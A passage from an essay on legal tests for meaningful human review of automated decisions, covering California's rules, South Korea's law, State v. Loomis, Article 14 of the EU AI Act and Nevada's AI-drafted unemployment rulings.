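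California has the most precise test of these. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The rules don't apply if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business generally has to tell people about the software and let them opt out. For many decisions, it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who meets similar conditions.

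Since March 2024, people in South Korea have had the right to refuse a decision made by a "completely automated" system if it significantly affects their rights or duties. For example, if a company rejects a job applicant purely on the result of an AI interview, she may be able to refuse that decision and have a person consider her instead. She can't refuse if she consented to the automated decision, or if the decision was needed for a contract or authorised by law, but she can still ask for an explanation. The regulator looks for substantial involvement by someone with the authority to decide, so a manager's approval of a list of rejections he hasn't read shouldn't count as a human decision.

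American courts have instead asked how much software may influence a judge. In 2013, police in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

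The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but limited how judges may use risk scores such as those from COMPAS. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They must also see written warnings, for example that COMPAS relies on data about groups and that some studies have raised questions about how it treats minority offenders.

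The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but it is hard to see how anyone could have checked. A judge who has seen a high score can almost always find something else in a criminal's record to justify a long sentence, and may sincerely believe it was the real reason. The Wisconsin test is weaker than the SCHUFA one on this point, because the CJEU relied on evidence of what lenders usually did with low scores, while the Wisconsin court largely accepted one judge's account of his own thinking.

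### Oversight under the AI Act

Nora's bank will also have to follow the EU's AI Act, which treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, whoever builds a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
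- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The Act also requires the bank to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control.

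Article 14 is broader than Article 22 in that it applies even where a person makes the final decision. But it doesn't require a person to make any particular decision, and most of its list concerns what an overseer could do. The list includes awareness of automation bias, though evidence from medicine suggests such awareness does little good. Like the American rules for health insurers, Article 14 doesn't cover how often reviewers are right. It could have required a measured result, such as the share of planted errors that an overseer catches.

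Banks don't have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, is 2 December 2027, according to an article in the National Law Review. This amendment is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22, though both are called "omnibus".

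### Nevada's draft rulings

All these definitions are harder to apply to a tool for unemployment appeals in Nevada than to a loan refusal. When the state turns down a claim for unemployment benefits, the worker can appeal to a referee, an official who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that the state had hired Google to build software that would read the hearing transcript, compare it with the law and earlier cases, and draft the ruling. The referee would then check the draft, change it if necessary and sign it. State officials wanted to clear a backlog, and they promised that a person would review every ruling before it went out.

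On paper, the referee easily qualifies as the human decision-maker. She is legally responsible for the ruling, she knows the subject, and she can rewrite the draft. She has also heard the worker speak, which gives her information that didn't come from the software. Cigna's doctors had no such information when they signed denials without opening the file. If California's test applied to a state agency, she would count as involved as long as she really analysed the draft and the evidence before deciding.

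Checking a document is usually quicker than writing one, so a careful review can still save time. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, which represents workers, went too far in telling Gizmodo that the state would save time only if the review was cursory. Suppose a referee takes three hours to write a ruling, and an hour to check a draft properly against the transcript. She saves two hours on each case. But if her managers expect her to sign six drafts an hour, she can't do the same check in the ten minutes she has for each.

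It also matters when she makes up her mind. If she decides who should win and then asks the software to write it up, the decision is hers, although the stated reasons may not be the ones that persuaded her. If she sees the draft first, she may remember the hearing as the draft describes it. The worker can't tell which happened, since the signed document would be the same either way.

Based on the SCHUFA judgment, one could argue that if Nevada's referees signed almost every draft unchanged, producing the draft was already the decision. The comparison isn't exact, because the CJEU was concerned about a gap between two companies, and in Nevada one agency controls the whole process. A high rate of agreement also proves less in Nevada, because drafts based on a full hearing might usually be right, and a careful referee would then sign most of them.

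Courts reviewing unemployment cases in Nevada generally have to accept the agency's findings of fact if evidence supports them. If the software misreads a worker's testimony in a draft and the referee doesn't notice, a judge may later have little power to correct the mistake. The referee's check may therefore be the last good opportunity to catch it, so it is important to know whether she is carrying out that check.

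### What a court could check

These laws use different words, but much the same requirements recur. The person must have the authority to change the result, and the competence and information to judge it. She also needs enough time, which few of the laws mention but the other requirements depend on. Her judgement must also have a real influence on the outcome.

| Requirement | Evidence a court could ask for | What the evidence could miss |
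|---|---|---|
| Authority | Rules on overriding, staff targets, what happened to people who overrode | Staff who have the power but are afraid to use it |
| Competence | Qualifications, training, results on planted cases | Skill that fades between tests |
| Information | Records of which files the reviewer opened | Files that she opened but didn't read |
| Time | Cases per hour, time spent on each | Slow reviews that are still careless |
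| Influence | Overrides, and decisions made with the software's advice hidden | Changes in opposite directions that cancel out |

A reviewer's authority to override the system and the time spent on each decision are the easiest to verify. A court can read a rule that forbids overrides, as in Australian aged care, and can estimate the time per decision by dividing the hours worked in a day by the number of decisions signed. These checks are better at exposing a sham review than at proving that a review is sound, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file while thinking about something else.

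Influence is the hardest to verify and probably the most important. Suppose Nora's bank refuses 95 percent of applicants with low scores. This doesn't prove that it draws strongly on the score, since its employees might have refused most of these people anyway because of their debts and income. The bank could find out by hiding the score in a random tenth of cases, much as the Dane County trial hid its risk score from the judge. If employees who can't see the score refuse 90 percent of the same kind of applicant, seeing it makes little difference to the overall refusal rate. If they refuse 60 percent, seeing the score changes the decision from yes to no for at least 35 in every 100 of these applicants.

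The CJEU didn't say how large that number has to be before a lender "draws strongly" on a score, and the Wisconsin court didn't give a number for "determinative" either. A judge would have to set a threshold, or at least decide whether 35 is high enough. That would still be better than asking the employee whether the score influenced her.

Neither Nora nor a worker in Nevada can run this test, because only the bank or the agency has the records. EU law already requires organisations to show that they handle personal data lawfully, and Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it couldn't show who its reviewers were or what they knew. A legislature could go further and treat a decision as automated unless the organisation has recorded what the reviewer saw, how long she took and how often she changed the result.
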